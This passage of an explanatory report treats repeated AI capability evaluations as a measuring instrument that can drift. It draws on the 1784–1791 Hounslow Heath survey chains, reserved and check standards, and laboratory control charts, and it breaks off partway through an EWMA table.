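# Detecting instrument drift with a reserved reference: surveying chains, check standards and repeated AI capability measurements

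## What can change between two measurements of an AI system

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do. Software gives the system a set of tasks, collects its answers or actions, and marks them. Companies, governments and outside researchers repeat such tests as new systems appear, and they read the scores as a record of progress. Suppose a model scores 60% on a set of tasks in March and its successor scores 66% on the same tasks in September. The new model may be better, or somebody may have raised a time limit or fixed a bug in the marking program between the two dates, and the old model might also have scored 66% if rerun in September.

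In any field that measures the same quantity repeatedly, a change in the result may come from the thing measured or from the instrument. A common remedy is to keep an object whose value should not change and measure it again. In AI evaluation, that object would be a fixed set of tasks, a fixed model, or both.

### The parts that produce a score

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) describes the evaluation pipeline as an instrument. The pipeline has several parts, and each can change while the others stay the same.

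A model's *weights* are the numbers set during training, and they largely determine how it responds. An evaluator who has a copy of the weights can confirm that the file is identical each time. Many models, however, are available only through an API (application programming interface), which the evaluator uses to send requests over the internet to a named model. If the provider switches that name to newer weights, the evaluator's code still runs as before but measures a different model.

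The *serving stack* is the hardware and software that produce a model's outputs from its weights. It includes the inference engine, which does the arithmetic, and the chat template, which lays out a conversation in the format used in training. A provider may start storing the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory (quantisation), or keep using an outdated template. The research group Epoch AI, in a guide to running benchmarks, describes providers that cut answers off below the advertised length limit. A truncated answer often lacks its last line, where the result should be, and so counts as wrong.

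The next thing that can change is the *harness*, which is all the software and settings that present tasks to a model, run its actions and score them. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the "evaluation harness", which runs and grades the tasks, from the "agent harness" or scaffold, which lets a model act. This report uses "harness" for both.

The *scaffold* is the part of the harness that gives a model its prompts, its tools (such as a command line or a web browser) and the loop in which it acts, receives the result and acts again. If a routine scaffold update lowers the cap on steps from 100 to 50, the model will no longer be able to finish some long tasks that it used to finish.

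The agent's commands run in an *execution environment*, usually a virtual machine or a container. Rebuilding it in September may bring in a newer version of a code library that makes a correct solution crash. If the agent can search the web, the web is also part of the environment. Epoch AI points out that some sites re-host parts of benchmark problems, so evaluators have to keep adding to their list of blocked domains. A page with the answers can appear in July even if the evaluation team has changed nothing.

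Anthropic defines a *task* as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and either can change. The maintainers of a public benchmark may correct a wrong answer key without renaming the benchmark. The set of tasks can also shrink. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, when it evaluated its models o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure trouble. If the missing problems are harder than average, the score will be higher than it would be on the full set.

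The *scorer* is the part of the harness that marks each answer as correct or incorrect. For multiple-choice questions, it may be a few lines of code that look for a letter in the last line. For programming tasks, it is a suite of software tests. A second language model often marks open-ended answers, and it has its own weights, serving stack and prompt. If its provider updates it in June, the same answer may fail in March and pass in September.

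Last, the *analysis code* that turns individual marks into a headline number can change. If an agent succeeds in 75% of its attempts at a task and gets three attempts, the chance that all three succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%, while the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. Evaluators use both measures, and switching from one to the other changes the result even when every transcript stays the same. Error handling is a smaller example. An evaluator can count a request that the provider's server rejected as a failed task, or resend it until it goes through.

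Which of these parts belong to the instrument depends on the claim the evaluator wants to make. Anthropic notes that a test of "an agent" tests the harness and model together. That suits a company selling a coding assistant, because its customers get the weights, scaffold and serving stack as one product, and a new scaffold is then a change in the thing measured. For a government institute that tracks what successive models can do, the same scaffold is part of the instrument. The evaluator has to draw this line before asking whether the instrument has changed. In the March and September example, the thing measured is the model's weights, and everything else is the measuring setup.

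### Drift and silent change

In its international vocabulary of metrology, the science of measurement, the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines *instrumental drift* as a "continuous or incremental change over time in indication" that arises in the instrument itself. A note excludes changes in the quantity being measured and in any recognised influence quantity, meaning a condition such as temperature that affects the reading and that the operator knows to allow for. The *drift* entry (2001) in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, describes drift as generally slow and continuous.

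That description suits a spring that loses tension, but software more often changes in steps, when a new version replaces the old one. *Drift* therefore has a slightly broader meaning here: any change over time, gradual or sudden, in an instrument's readings when the thing measured has not changed. Some AI writing uses the word in almost the opposite sense, for a change in the thing measured. Anthropic advises developers to continuously run the tasks that their agent already passes "to catch any drift", by which it chiefly means a decline in the agent.

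A *silent change* is a change to the measuring setup that nobody announces or records with the results. It can cause drift, but either can occur without the other. For example, a provider can replace its hardware without telling anyone, and every score may stay the same. If an evaluator announces a longer time limit and the old model's score rises as a result, the instrument has drifted even though the change was not silent.

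Good records reduce the number of changes that go unnoticed. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of governments that work on AI measurement, recommends that evaluators keep full logs and record the model version, the provider, the exact code version and all relevant settings. But evaluators can't see most of a commercial provider's inference engine, so they can't fully record it. NAAIMES warns that changes on the provider's side can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to detect from aggregate results. It suggests comparing early results with scores published by the developer or others, and investigating any substantial discrepancy. This should catch a serving stack that is badly wrong from the start, but it could easily miss one that shifts scores by two points between March and September, because the published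 scores come from other setups and may differ by that much anyway.

### Reserved standards and check standards

A calibration laboratory keeps objects of known value, called standards, in several grades. To calibrate a standard is to compare it with a better one and note the difference. JCGM defines a *reference measurement standard* as the one an organisation designates for calibrating its other standards. An older definition, reprinted in *Definitions* (2003) by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adds that a *reference standard* is generally the best available at a given place. Laboratories use the reference standard sparingly and do their everyday measuring with a *working standard*, which therefore wears. JCGM notes that they usually calibrate the working standard against the reference standard.

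A *check standard* is a stable object that a laboratory measures repeatedly to test whether its measurement process still behaves as before. Customers' items differ from one day to the next, so when a balance begins to read slightly high, no single result looks odd. NIST's *Measurement Process Characterization* treats readings on the check standard as surrogates for the repeat measurements that a laboratory would make on customers' items if it had the time. The object should closely resemble those items and be available at all times. Under NIST's *Standard Operating Procedure for Control Charts of Check Standards* (2019), the laboratory measures the check standard whenever it uses the relevant procedure to calibrate anything, or on a set schedule if the workload is heavy. It plots the results on a control chart, a graph with limits drawn from past data. An evaluator who tests a different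 model every month is in much the same position.

These terms are used less consistently in practice. JCGM notes that "check standard" is sometimes another name for a working standard, and the draft of the vocabulary's next edition, ISO's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), has entries for reference and working standards but none for check standards. NIST's *Recommended Standard Operating Procedure for a Process Measurement Assurance Program* (2019) uses "check standard" for two different roles. A check standard that monitors the measurement process needs at least 25 measurements in each calibration interval. One that guards another standard should be used less than a quarter as often as that standard, so that it wears less.

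A *check standard* is an object that is useful because people measure it often, and a *reserved standard* is one that people protect by rarely using it. In 1791, surveyors used a reserved standard when they compared two steel chains to find how far the working one had stretched. A yearly comparison of this sort can show how much the working standard has changed in total, but it gives little idea of when the change happened, and with so few readings it is hard to judge how much the comparison itself scatters. Frequent measurements of a check standard show both the timing and the scatter, but they also cause wear, so the check standard may itself have changed after hundreds of measurements.

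Running an AI model does not change its weights, so an evaluator can measure a frozen model as often as the budget allows. The tasks, however, wear through exposure. Developers tune their systems on a much-used set, and its answers end up in training data, so higher scores no longer show greater ability. NAAIMES recommends keeping questions or answers private where possible. It also recommends reserving some items, typically 20–30%, for the final measurement and not looking at them while adjusting prompts. A *held-back set*, which evaluators keep unpublished and rarely use, is a reserved standard.

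The held-back set would make a poor check standard. Running it every week through an outside company's API to monitor that company's serving stack would repeatedly send the company the questions, so the set would gradually stop being a reserve. For weekly monitoring with a frozen model, published tasks may work just as well, because the model can no longer be trained on the answers.

### What a fixed reference can separate

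"A fixed reference" can mean more than one thing in AI evaluation. A *reference task* is a task that evaluators keep fixed and rerun so that they can compare scores from different times. A *reference model* is a model that they keep fixed and rerun for the same purpose. One run of the reference models on the reference tasks is a *reference run*. Leaving chance aside, what an evaluator can infer from a changed score depends on which of them stayed fixed:

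| Fixed from March to September | Possible sources of a change in the score |
|---|---|
| Tasks only | A different model; a changed setup |
| Model only | Different tasks; a changed setup |
| Tasks and model | A changed setup |

Many published comparisons have the form of the top row. To see why fixed tasks are not enough, write S(A, March) for the score of the old model A with the setup of March, and S(B, September) for the score of its successor B with the setup of September. The difference between them splits into two parts:

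S(B, September) − S(A, March) = [S(B, September) − S(A, September)] + [S(A, September) − S(A, March)]

The first bracket compares the two models under one setup. The second is the drift, the difference between the two setups for one model. Both contain S(A, September), which nobody measured. Without it, the six points could be all improvement or all drift, or B could be two points worse than A while the change in setup added eight points. If the evaluator reruns A in September and it scores 64%, then four of the six points came from the setup and two from the model.

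The arithmetic holds only if A is the same model in September, with the same weights. The NIST handbook lists three possible causes when readings on a check standard shift and stay shifted: a change or damage to the reference standards, a change or damage to the check standard itself, or a change of procedure. An evaluator whose reference score shifts has similar causes to check, including the possibility that the provider has changed the reference model without changing its name. Scores also vary when nothing has changed, so a single rerun at 61% would prove little. NAAIMES notes that outputs differ between runs even at temperature zero, the setting that should remove random choice from a model's output, for reasons such as how a provider batches requests.

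A change may also affect B but not A. Suppose September's setup allows twice as much working time, but A always stops early. A scores 60% again, so the rerun shows no drift, yet B might have scored only 62% under the old limit. The first bracket is still a correct comparison under September's setup, but the evaluator cannot conclude that the setup made no difference to the published gain.

A rerun also cannot expose a fault that was present all along. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, an article on a software vendor's site, describes a newer model that had begun to limit the number of rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. When an Anthropic engineer fixed the defect, much of the newer model's apparent improvement disappeared. If the defect had been there from the start, rerunning the older model would have reproduced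 its old score and given no sign of the problem. According to NIST's handbook, check standards have the same limitation: if a process was wrong from the beginning, controlling it guarantees only that its measurements are comparable with one another.

It is still unclear whether reference runs can reveal silent changes in the software that runs and scores AI evaluations, how small a change they can detect, and how often an evaluator would have to repeat the runs. Direct experience is scarce. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its 2026 invitation to comment on a draft guide, NIST wrote that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation were "only beginning to emerge". Much of the evidence therefore comes from the history of surveying, the routines of calibration laboratories, and cases in medicine and schools where reference items misled the people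 who relied on them. Statistical theory helps determine how many runs it takes to tell a change from chance. The evidence from AI itself includes experiments that vary the harness while the model stays fixed, monitoring data and incident reports from deployed systems, and audits that test whether supposedly fixed benchmark tasks stay fixed.

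## The Hounslow Heath chains: what the survey record of 1784 to 1791 shows

Surveyors used the two steel chains of 1791 to measure a baseline, the one line in a triangulation whose length is measured along the ground. From each end of the baseline, they measure the angle to a distant landmark, then calculate the other two sides of the triangle. Each new side can serve as the base of another triangle, so most of the remaining work is measuring angles. If the measured length of the baseline is one part in 10,000 too long, so is every distance computed from it.

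In 1784 Major-General William Roy measured such a line, a little over five miles long, on Hounslow Heath, a flat stretch of ground west of London. Kelsey's 1958 lecture, *General Roy's Measurement of the Hounslow Heath Base, 1784*, describes this as the beginning of the first organised survey in the country and says it led to the formation of the Ordnance Survey, the national mapping agency, in 1791.

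### Roy's rods, 1784

In *An Account of the Measurement of a Base on Hounslow-Heath* (1785), Roy writes that he ordered a 100-foot steel chain from the London instrument maker Jesse Ramsden and used it for a rough first measurement. For the precise measurement, his party laid three deal (pine) rods, each about 20 feet long, end to end. A fourth deal rod, the standard, stayed shut in a chest except when Roy compared the other three with it.

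Deal swells in damp air, and the summer was wet. On some days the rods agreed with the standard. After rain on 19 July they exceeded it by 1/30 inch, and on 26 July by 1/15 inch. The larger difference would have added up to more than 7½ feet over the whole base. The chest only partly protected the standard. Ramsden had found that a large plank in his workshop lengthened by 0.0041 inch overnight and shrank back during the day, and Roy supposed that the standard rod did much the same. He could not check this because planing had spoiled the brass points he needed to compare the rod with a brass scale. He therefore estimated a correction of 3.4 inches for the standard's own swelling, added it to the 20.8 inches from his comparisons, and corrected the base by 24.2 inches.

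That correction was almost entirely wrong. Roy measured the base again with three glass tubes in wooden cases, and the result implied that he had overestimated the swelling by about 21 inches. Marks left in the ground showed that nearly all of the 21 inches arose in the 810 rod lengths the party had measured in July. Over the other 560, nearest the north-western end, the corrected rod measurement agreed with the glass-tube measurement to 0.2 inch. Roy thought he had lost a little each time he butted one rod against the next, but he attributed most of the error to the rods drying out and shrinking sooner than he had assumed. He had compared them with the standard at most three times a day. Each comparison may have been accurate when he made it but a poor guide to the rods' length in the hours between comparisons.

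The glass rods gave a length of 27,404.7 feet. On the first day he used them, Roy measured 1,000 feet with both the rods and Ramsden's chain. The two end marks lay 0.2 inch apart, and the known expansion of steel and glass explained all but 0.0206 inch of that. Over the full base, the unexplained difference would come to 0.565 inch. Roy called the agreement astonishing and wanted to continue the comparison, but measuring twice was slow, the summer was nearly over and the troughs that held the chain had proved defective. He thought the chain had not perceptibly stretched in use, though he had no second chain to compare it with.

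### Two new chains

After Roy's death the Duke of Richmond, who headed the Board of Ordnance, bought two new 100-foot chains from Ramsden and ordered a remeasurement of the base. Williams, Mudge and Dalby explain why he thought it necessary in *An Account of the Trigonometrical Survey* (1795). The first measurement had used glass rods, which were a new method. The ends of two rods had rested on the same trestle, which could tilt when the party lifted one rod off. A trial in the Duke's garden confirmed that the remaining rod moved. This would have made the base seem too short, while other faults, such as rods sagging between their supports, would have made it seem too long. The errors might have cancelled, but the surveyors held that nobody should assume so without estimating them.

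Each new chain had 40 links of half-inch-square steel. In use, it lay in a straight row of wooden troughs, with a 56-pound weight pulling it tight and five thermometers beside it. The surveyors planned to measure with chain B and keep chain A as the standard.

Williams and colleagues describe first comparing the two chains, A and B. Once the thermometers held steady, they lined up the ends of one chain with marks on fixed brass scales, then quickly lifted it out and stretched the other in its place. They lined up one end of the second chain with its mark and used a micrometer screw to measure how far the other end was from its mark, which gave the difference in length. One division of the screw equalled 1/260 inch, and they could judge quarters of a division by eye. On 29 July, at 75°F, A was 6½ divisions longer than B, and they got the same result when they swapped the chains back. At 67½°F,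 the difference was 6 divisions both ways. They took the mean, 6¼ divisions.

The comparison was much easier because both chains were steel, so a change in temperature altered their lengths by nearly the same amount. One degree Fahrenheit changes 100 feet of the chain by 0.0075 inch, or about two divisions. Each chain must have shortened by some 14½ divisions between the two sets of readings, but the difference between them changed by only half a division. Roy's comparison of a steel chain with glass rods lacked this advantage, so he had to calculate the expansion of each from its own thermometers.

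### Which chain stayed in reserve

The surveyors measured the base with both chains, although later accounts usually say that they used one and kept the other unused. They began with B on 15 August. After 38 chain lengths, one of its links looked slightly bent, so they compared B with A and sent it to Ramsden for straightening. They then measured the other 236 chain lengths with A, the intended standard, and B became the standard instead. They finished on 28 September and compared the chains once more.

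| Comparison | A longer than B, in divisions | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Before the measurement | 6.25 | |
| After B had measured 38 chain lengths | 4.5 | B longer by 1.75 |
| After A had measured 236 chain lengths | 14.2 | A longer by 9.7 |

Chain B had lengthened by 1.75/260 = 0.00673 inches and chain A by 9.7/260 = 0.0373 inches. Williams and colleagues attribute the change in A to wear in the joints. Comparing two chains gives only the difference between their lengths, so both figures are correct only if the idle chain kept its length.

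The record offers some support for that assumption, because the chains exchanged roles. B lengthened by 1.75/38 = 0.046 division per chain length measured, and A by 9.7/236 = 0.041. At A's rate, B would have lengthened by 1.56 divisions instead of 1.75. The difference of 0.19 is smaller than a quarter-division, the finest reading anyone could make. Two chains of the same pattern would behave like this if use stretched the working chain while the other stayed the same length. The evidence is not strong, since an error of a quarter-division in B's small total could put its rate anywhere from 0.039 to 0.053.

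B's repair is a weak point in the series of comparisons. The reading of 4.5 divisions dates from before Ramsden straightened the link, and the reading of 14.2 from after. If the straightening had lengthened B, the surveyors would have underestimated A's wear by the same amount. Ramsden found no change in B's length, so any such error was too small for him to detect.

The surveyors no longer trusted the damaged chain B in the field, but it could still serve as a standard, because a standard only has to keep its length, not survive the weeks of handling that a working chain goes through.

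A machine-read scan of the 1795 paper gives the final difference between the chains as 14 3/10 divisions and then, in the same sentence, as 14.2. The subtraction that follows, 14.2 − 4.5 = 9.7, works only with 14.2, and Williams and colleagues use 9.7 again when they convert the wear to inches. The fraction is therefore probably a misprint or a misreading of 2/10. Checking the manuscript, Williams, Dalby and Mudge's *Account of the trigonometrical survey carried on in the years 1791-4*, in the Royal Society's archive could settle the matter. Either reading gives nearly the same length for the base, because a tenth of a division in A's wear changes it by less than 1/20 inch.

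### Ramsden's attempts to calibrate the chains

The comparisons showed how much each chain had changed, but not its length in feet. The surveyors relied on Ramsden for that measurement, and he had trouble with one standard after another.

Before the survey, Ramsden had compared both chains with brass points set in the stone coping of the wall of St James's churchyard. Williams and colleagues report that he later forgot the temperature at which he made the comparison. It was of little use without that temperature, because a change of one degree alters the length of the steel by 2 inches over 274 chain lengths. Ramsden repeated the comparison after the fieldwork, but the coping seemed to have changed length, and some of its stones stood half an inch above their neighbours. He also had his great plank, with points copied from a brass standard, but it expanded and contracted every day.

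Ramsden then made a new standard, a cast-iron bar 21 feet long. He chose cast iron because it expands almost as much as the steel of the chains (0.0074 inch per degree on 100 feet, against 0.0075), so the effect of a small temperature error would nearly cancel. In November 1791 he took his brass scale to the Royal Society, left it beside the Society's own for about 24 hours and found the two exactly equal. From his scale he marked off 20 feet on the iron bar at 54°F. He then measured each chain against the bar in five successive parts, in the Duke of Marlborough's riding-house, which had good light and shelter from sun and wind.

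Chain A was 0.114 inch longer than 100 feet and chain B 0.058 inch longer. The temperature in the riding-house was 51½°F, and adjusting to the 54°F of the bar added only 0.00025 inch to each. The difference between the chains was therefore 0.056 inch, or 14.6 divisions. The surveyors had found 14.2 divisions in the field with a different method. The results differ by about 0.0014 inch in 100 feet, which is good evidence that both methods measured the difference correctly. This agreement does not check the bar, because an error in the bar would have affected both chains equally.

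Ramsden obtained these lengths after the chains had been used in the survey and had stretched. The survey had no usable calibration from before the measurement, so the surveyors could work out how much shorter the chains had been at the start only from the field comparisons.

### Half the wear

Suppose a chain stretches by the same amount with each length it measures, and by *w* in total over *n* lengths. After *k* lengths it has stretched by *kw/n*, and its average stretch over the whole job is *w*/2. Ramsden measured the chains at the end, when they had stretched by the full *w*, so their average length during the work was his figure minus *w*/2.

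For A this gives 0.11425 − 0.01865 = 0.0956 inch over 100 feet, and for B 0.05825 − 0.00336 = 0.05489 inch. Williams and colleagues use these two numbers but at one point describe them as the lengths of the chains before the measurement. That must be a slip of wording, because they would have had to subtract all of the wear to recover the starting lengths, and their heading for the correction refers to half.

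Over the whole base, the subtraction comes to 236 × 0.01865 inch for A and 38 × 0.00336 inch for B, together about 4.5 inches. Nearly all of it depends on the assumption that A stretched steadily. The right correction for A would have been close to zero if it had stretched entirely on the first day, since it would then have been at its final length almost throughout, and 8.8 inches if it had stretched only at the very end. Taking half puts the estimate for A in the middle of that range, so it cannot be wrong by more than 4.4 inches.

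B provides the only evidence about when the stretching occurred within the 1791 season. If A had stretched evenly during the first half of its work and then stopped, its correction should be 2.2 inches instead of 4.4. But it would then have stretched by 0.082 division per chain length during that half, and a similar chain would have lengthened by about 3 divisions in its first 38 lengths. B lengthened by 1.75 divisions, which counts against a very uneven pattern, provided that the two chains wore alike.

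### From chain lengths to feet

The surveyors counted 274 chain lengths and a remainder of 21.055 inches. They turned this into a length in feet as follows, with each step here rounded to three decimals:

| Step | Feet |
|---|---|
| 274 chain lengths of 100 feet, plus the remainder | 27,401.755 |
| Average excess of the chains over 100 feet: (236 × 0.0956 + 38 × 0.05489) / 12 | + 2.054 |
| Expansion of the chains above 54°F | + 2.852 |
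| Change from feet marked at 54°F to feet at 62°F | − 2.260 |
| Slopes | − 0.086 |
| Length of the base | 27,404.3155 |

The third row comes from the thermometer readings taken beside the chain. Williams and colleagues added them all up and got 96,795.25 degrees. Dividing that sum by 5, for the five thermometers, and then by 274 gives an average of 70.65°F, which is 16.65 degrees above the temperature at which Ramsden had marked the iron bar. Each degree lengthened each chain by 0.0075 inch, so the total expansion is 16.65 × 274 × 0.0075 = 34.2 inches, or 2.852 feet.

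The fourth row corrects for the definition of the foot. Surveyors stated lengths in feet as measured by a brass scale at 62°F. Ramsden marked off his feet at 54°F, when the brass was slightly shorter, so the measured number of feet was too high. The last correction converts the lengths the party measured along sloping lines to horizontal lengths.

Wear had a much smaller effect than temperature, 4.5 inches compared with 34. But the surveyors knew that temperature mattered and could read it off a thermometer every few minutes. Wear did not show up in the daily field-book, and without a second chain they would have had no direct way to measure it.

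### Comparison with Roy's result

At the same level and temperature, Roy's published length was 27,404.7925 feet, which is 5.7 inches more than the chains gave. Williams and colleagues found that much of this figure came from a mistake in his calculation. Ramsden had set the glass rods to length from a brass scale when both were at 68°F. To convert to feet at 62°F, Roy added the expansion of brass over 6 degrees, 1.6946 feet on the whole base. But he had also reckoned the expansion of the glass from 62°F, as if the rods had their stated length at that temperature, when at 62°F they were shorter than at 68°F. He should have added only the difference between the two materials:

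6 × (3.38938 − 1.41658) / 12 = 0.9864 feet

The numbers in brackets are the expansions of brass and glass, in inches per degree, over the whole base. (The scan has an equals sign where the minus should be.) Roy's base was therefore 0.7082 foot, or 8.5 inches, too long. The mistake was in the arithmetic, so comparing the rods with a standard could not have exposed it. But Roy had published his steps in enough detail for others to find it ten years later.

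The correction also explains why books give different lengths for Roy's base:

| Length in feet | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 27,406.26 | Deal rods, which Roy rejected |
| 27,404.7925 | Glass rods, at the level of the lower end of the base |
| 27,404.7219 | Glass rods, reduced to sea level |
| 27,404.7 | Roy's rounded final figure |
| 27,404.0843 | Glass rods, lower end, without the 0.7082-foot mistake |
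| 27,404.01 | Glass rods, sea level, without the mistake |

With the mistake removed, the glass rods gave 27,404.0843 feet and the chains 27,404.3155, a difference of about 2¾ inches in five miles. The 1791 result is longer than Roy's corrected figure and shorter only than his uncorrected one, although some later accounts call it the shorter of the two. Williams and colleagues took the mean, 27,404.2 feet, as the true length.

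The wear correction of 4.5 inches is larger than this remaining difference. If the surveyors had used Ramsden's final chain lengths without allowing for wear, they would have obtained about 27,404.69 feet, more than 7 inches above the corrected result from the glass rods. If they had also overlooked Roy's mistake, their result would have agreed with his published 27,404.79 to about 1.2 inches, a closer match from two unrelated errors than the careful work produced. Similarly, a new AI evaluation setup that reproduces a model's old score may still contain a fault, if a second fault happens to offset it.

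Roy had multiplied the result of his 1,000-foot trial by 27 to predict a difference of 0.565 inch, about a fifth of the actual 2¾ inches. The trial covered less than 4% of the base on a single day, with an older chain of a different pattern. The final difference was 0.10 inch per 1,000 feet, compared with 0.02 inch in the trial. An average error of one degree in the thermometers beside his chain would account for almost all of that gap, since it changes the expected length of 1,000 feet of steel by 0.076 inch. Roy remarked that thermometers seldom agree well enough to avoid a much larger error than the one he found, so the close agreement that day was probably luck.

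### Salisbury Plain, 1794

Three years later the survey measured a second baseline, nearly seven miles long, on Salisbury Plain to check the triangles that by then ran westward from Hounslow Heath. The surveyors used the same two chains, which had been stored in a dry place in the Tower of London and regularly inspected and oiled. A comparison before the work gave the same difference in length that Ramsden had found in 1791, so storage had not changed the length of one chain relative to the other.

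The usual account is correct for this baseline. Chain A did all the measuring, 366 chain lengths over seven weeks, and chain B was used only for comparison. B had already measured 38 lengths in 1791, and one of its links had been straightened, but it was properly reserved for this baseline.

When the surveyors compared the chains at the end, A had lengthened by one division. At its 1791 rate it would have lengthened by 15. Williams and colleagues thought the work on Hounslow Heath had smoothed the joints, so little was left to wear away. They again corrected for half the wear, which came to only 0.7 inch over the whole base. They added this correction, where in 1791 they had subtracted it, because Ramsden's calibration now came before the use instead of after it. If they had skipped the comparison and assumed the earlier rate, they would have added more than 10 inches. The rate of drift in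 one period did not predict the rate in the next, even though the chain, the method and several of the people were the same.

The result also casts some doubt on the correction for Hounslow Heath. A's wear must have slowed at some point, and if it was already slowing during August and September 1791, A spent most of that job closer to its final length than the half-wear rule assumes. The true base would then be slightly longer than 27,404.3155 feet, and the disagreement with the glass rods slightly larger. B's modest wear over its first 38 lengths suggests that the effect was not extreme. A few more comparisons with B during the job would have shown when A stretched, but each one required steady weather and a pause in the work.

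The surveyors could also compute the length of the Salisbury Plain base from the Hounslow Heath base, through the triangles between them. The computed length differed from the measured one by less than an inch. An error of 4.5 inches at Hounslow Heath would have grown to 6 inches on the longer line, so the agreement makes a large mistake in the adopted length less likely. Errors in the angles could still have offset such a mistake. However, the foot used for both baselines came from the Royal Society's brass standard, by way of Roy's scale or Ramsden's. If that standard had been wrong, both lengths would have been wrong in the same proportion, and the computed and measured lengths would have agreed just as closely.

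## Calibration laboratories: check standards and control charts

The surveyors made only three comparisons in the 1791 season, so they could not tell when chain A had stretched. A calibration laboratory avoids this problem by measuring a check standard in almost every working session.

Weighing is the simplest case. To find the mass of a customer's weight, a laboratory compares it on a balance with a reference weight of known mass and adds the difference to the reference's mass. In the same session, it measures one of its own weights, the check standard, in the same way. The result should match last month's to within the usual scatter.

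### Setting up the chart

In NIST's *Recommended Standard Operating Procedure for Control Charts for Calibration of Mass Standards* (2019), the first step is to decide what one chart should cover. The balance, the written procedure, the room, the operator and the check standard all affect the readings. A laboratory that uses a second balance or a second procedure typically needs a second chart. Many balances are less precise under heavy loads, so each load may need its own chart.

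The laboratory then chooses a stable check standard. This should resemble the reference standard if the aim is to monitor the standards, and customers' items if the aim is to monitor the process. NIST advises calibrating it with a better procedure than the one it will monitor, because an uncertain value makes drift and bias harder to see. NIST (2019) adds, in its procedure for measurement assurance, that this calibration should preferably use an independent standard, process or laboratory. The laboratory can then compare its own average for the check standard, x̄, with the independent value, x_cal:

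E_n = (x̄ − x_cal) / √(U² + U_cal²)

U and U_cal are the expanded uncertainties of the two values, the margins within which each should lie with high confidence. If E_n is above 1 or below −1, the laboratory has to look for the cause. Unlike the chart, this comparison can reveal an error that was there from the start.

The laboratory then takes baseline readings. NIST requires at least seven and prefers 12 or more, with no two on the same day and the time of day varying as it does in normal work. It asks for 25 to 30 for statistically valid decisions. Its companion procedure, for calibrations of volume, length and time, requires readings on at least 12 different days.

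The separate days matter because a process usually varies more over weeks than within an hour. Eicke, Riley and Riley (1995), in *Metrology—Measurement Assurance Program Guidelines*, a handbook for NASA's laboratories, give the example of standard cells, which are batteries with a very steady voltage. The readings had a standard deviation, s_w, of about 0.1 microvolt within one session, but the total standard deviation, s, over ten days or so was 0.2 to 0.3 microvolt. Since s² = s_w² + s_b², where s_b is the standard deviation between days, an s of 0.2 gives an s_b of 0.17. A baseline from a single session would miss most of this scatter, so the limits would be too narrow and would flag ordinary readings as faults. An evaluator who runs a reference model 12 times in one afternoon to set limits for the whole year could make the same mistake if the provider's servers behave differently on other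 days.

From *n* baseline readings, the laboratory computes the mean and the standard deviation:

x̄ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

s = √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1) ]

It draws the mean as a central line, *warning limits* at x̄ ± 2s and *action limits* at x̄ ± 3s. If the process is steady and its readings are normally distributed, about 95% of them will fall within the warning limits and 99.73% within the action limits.

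NIST tells laboratories to keep these limits fixed between reviews. If they recalculated the limits after every reading, the limits would follow a slow drift and hide it. A review is due when there are as many new readings as old ones, or at least seven new ones. The laboratory then tests whether the mean and the standard deviation have changed. If neither has, it pools all the data and calculates new limits. NIST says reviews every three to twelve months are common. The control chart handbook from Nordtest (2026), a Nordic body that publishes test methods, also includes a yearly review.

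### Responding to a reading

If a reading falls between the warning and action limits, the laboratory checks the arithmetic and measures again. If the second value falls within the warning limits, work continues. If it does not, or if the first reading was outside the action limits and the arithmetic was right, the process is out of control. NIST then instructs the laboratory to reject every result since the last good reading of the check standard, look for the cause, and accept no new data until at least two successive readings fall within the warning limits. The bad reading stays on the chart, marked as a problem.

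How often a laboratory should measure its check standard depends largely on how many earlier results it would have to reject after a failed check. A laboratory that measures the standard monthly can lose a month of work. NIST considers it good practice to measure the standard at least once in each period of customers' measurements, and to alternate between check-standard and customer measurements for the most critical work.

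Readings can also form a suspicious pattern without crossing the action limits. NIST suggests investigating when two of the last three readings are beyond 2s on the same side of the mean, four of the last five are beyond 1s on the same side, eight in a row are on one side, six in a row rise or fall, or fourteen in a row alternate up and down. Each rule adds some false alarms. For example, eight readings from a steady process will all fall on one side of the mean about 1 time in 128.

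Eicke and colleagues advise against warning limits in routine work, and their own example shows why. They generated 25 random numbers from a distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and used the first ten as a baseline:

9.7, 10.4, 11.8, 10.0, 10.1, 9.5, 8.2, 11.5, 9.5, 10.5

The mean is 10.12 and the standard deviation 1.033, so the action limits are 7.02 and 13.22. Warning limits would be 8.05 and 12.19. The other 15 numbers all fall within the action limits, but two of them, 12.4 and 12.2, would have set off a warning although nothing had changed. Under NIST's procedure, each warning would have required one repeat measurement. A repeat is easy for a weight on a balance but may not be for a long AI evaluation.

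### The same readings on two charts

The chart described so far is a *Shewhart chart*, after Walter Shewhart, who introduced it in the 1920s for factory production. It judges each reading by itself. According to Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*, Roberts introduced an alternative in 1959, the *exponentially weighted moving average* (EWMA) chart, which combines the latest reading with all the earlier ones. SAS's *EWMACHART Statement*, a page in a statistics package's manual, defines the plotted value by a rule equivalent to this one:

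zᵢ = r·xᵢ + (1 − r)·zᵢ₋₁, with z₀ = x̄

The weight r lies between 0 and 1. With r = 0.2, the newest reading counts for 20% of the average, the one before it for 16% and the one before that for 12.8%. Averaging cancels some of the scatter, so the limits can be narrower:

x̄ ± 3s·√{ [r / (2 − r)]·[1 − (1 − r)²ⁱ] }

The term in the second square brackets soon approaches 1. For r = 0.2, the square root then equals one third, so the limits are one standard deviation from the mean instead of three.

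Suppose that the ten baseline numbers above are readings of a check standard, in micrograms above its nominal mass. The EWMA has been running for long enough that its limits have settled at 9.09 and 11.15, and it stands at 10.12. The balance then develops a fault and reads 1.0 too high, which is about one standard deviation. For the readings after the fault, take numbers 16 to 23 in Eicke and colleagues' series and add 1.0 to each:

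| Reading after the fault | Without the fault | With the fault | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8 | 11.8 | 10.46 |
| 2 | 9.2 | 10.2 | 10.40 |
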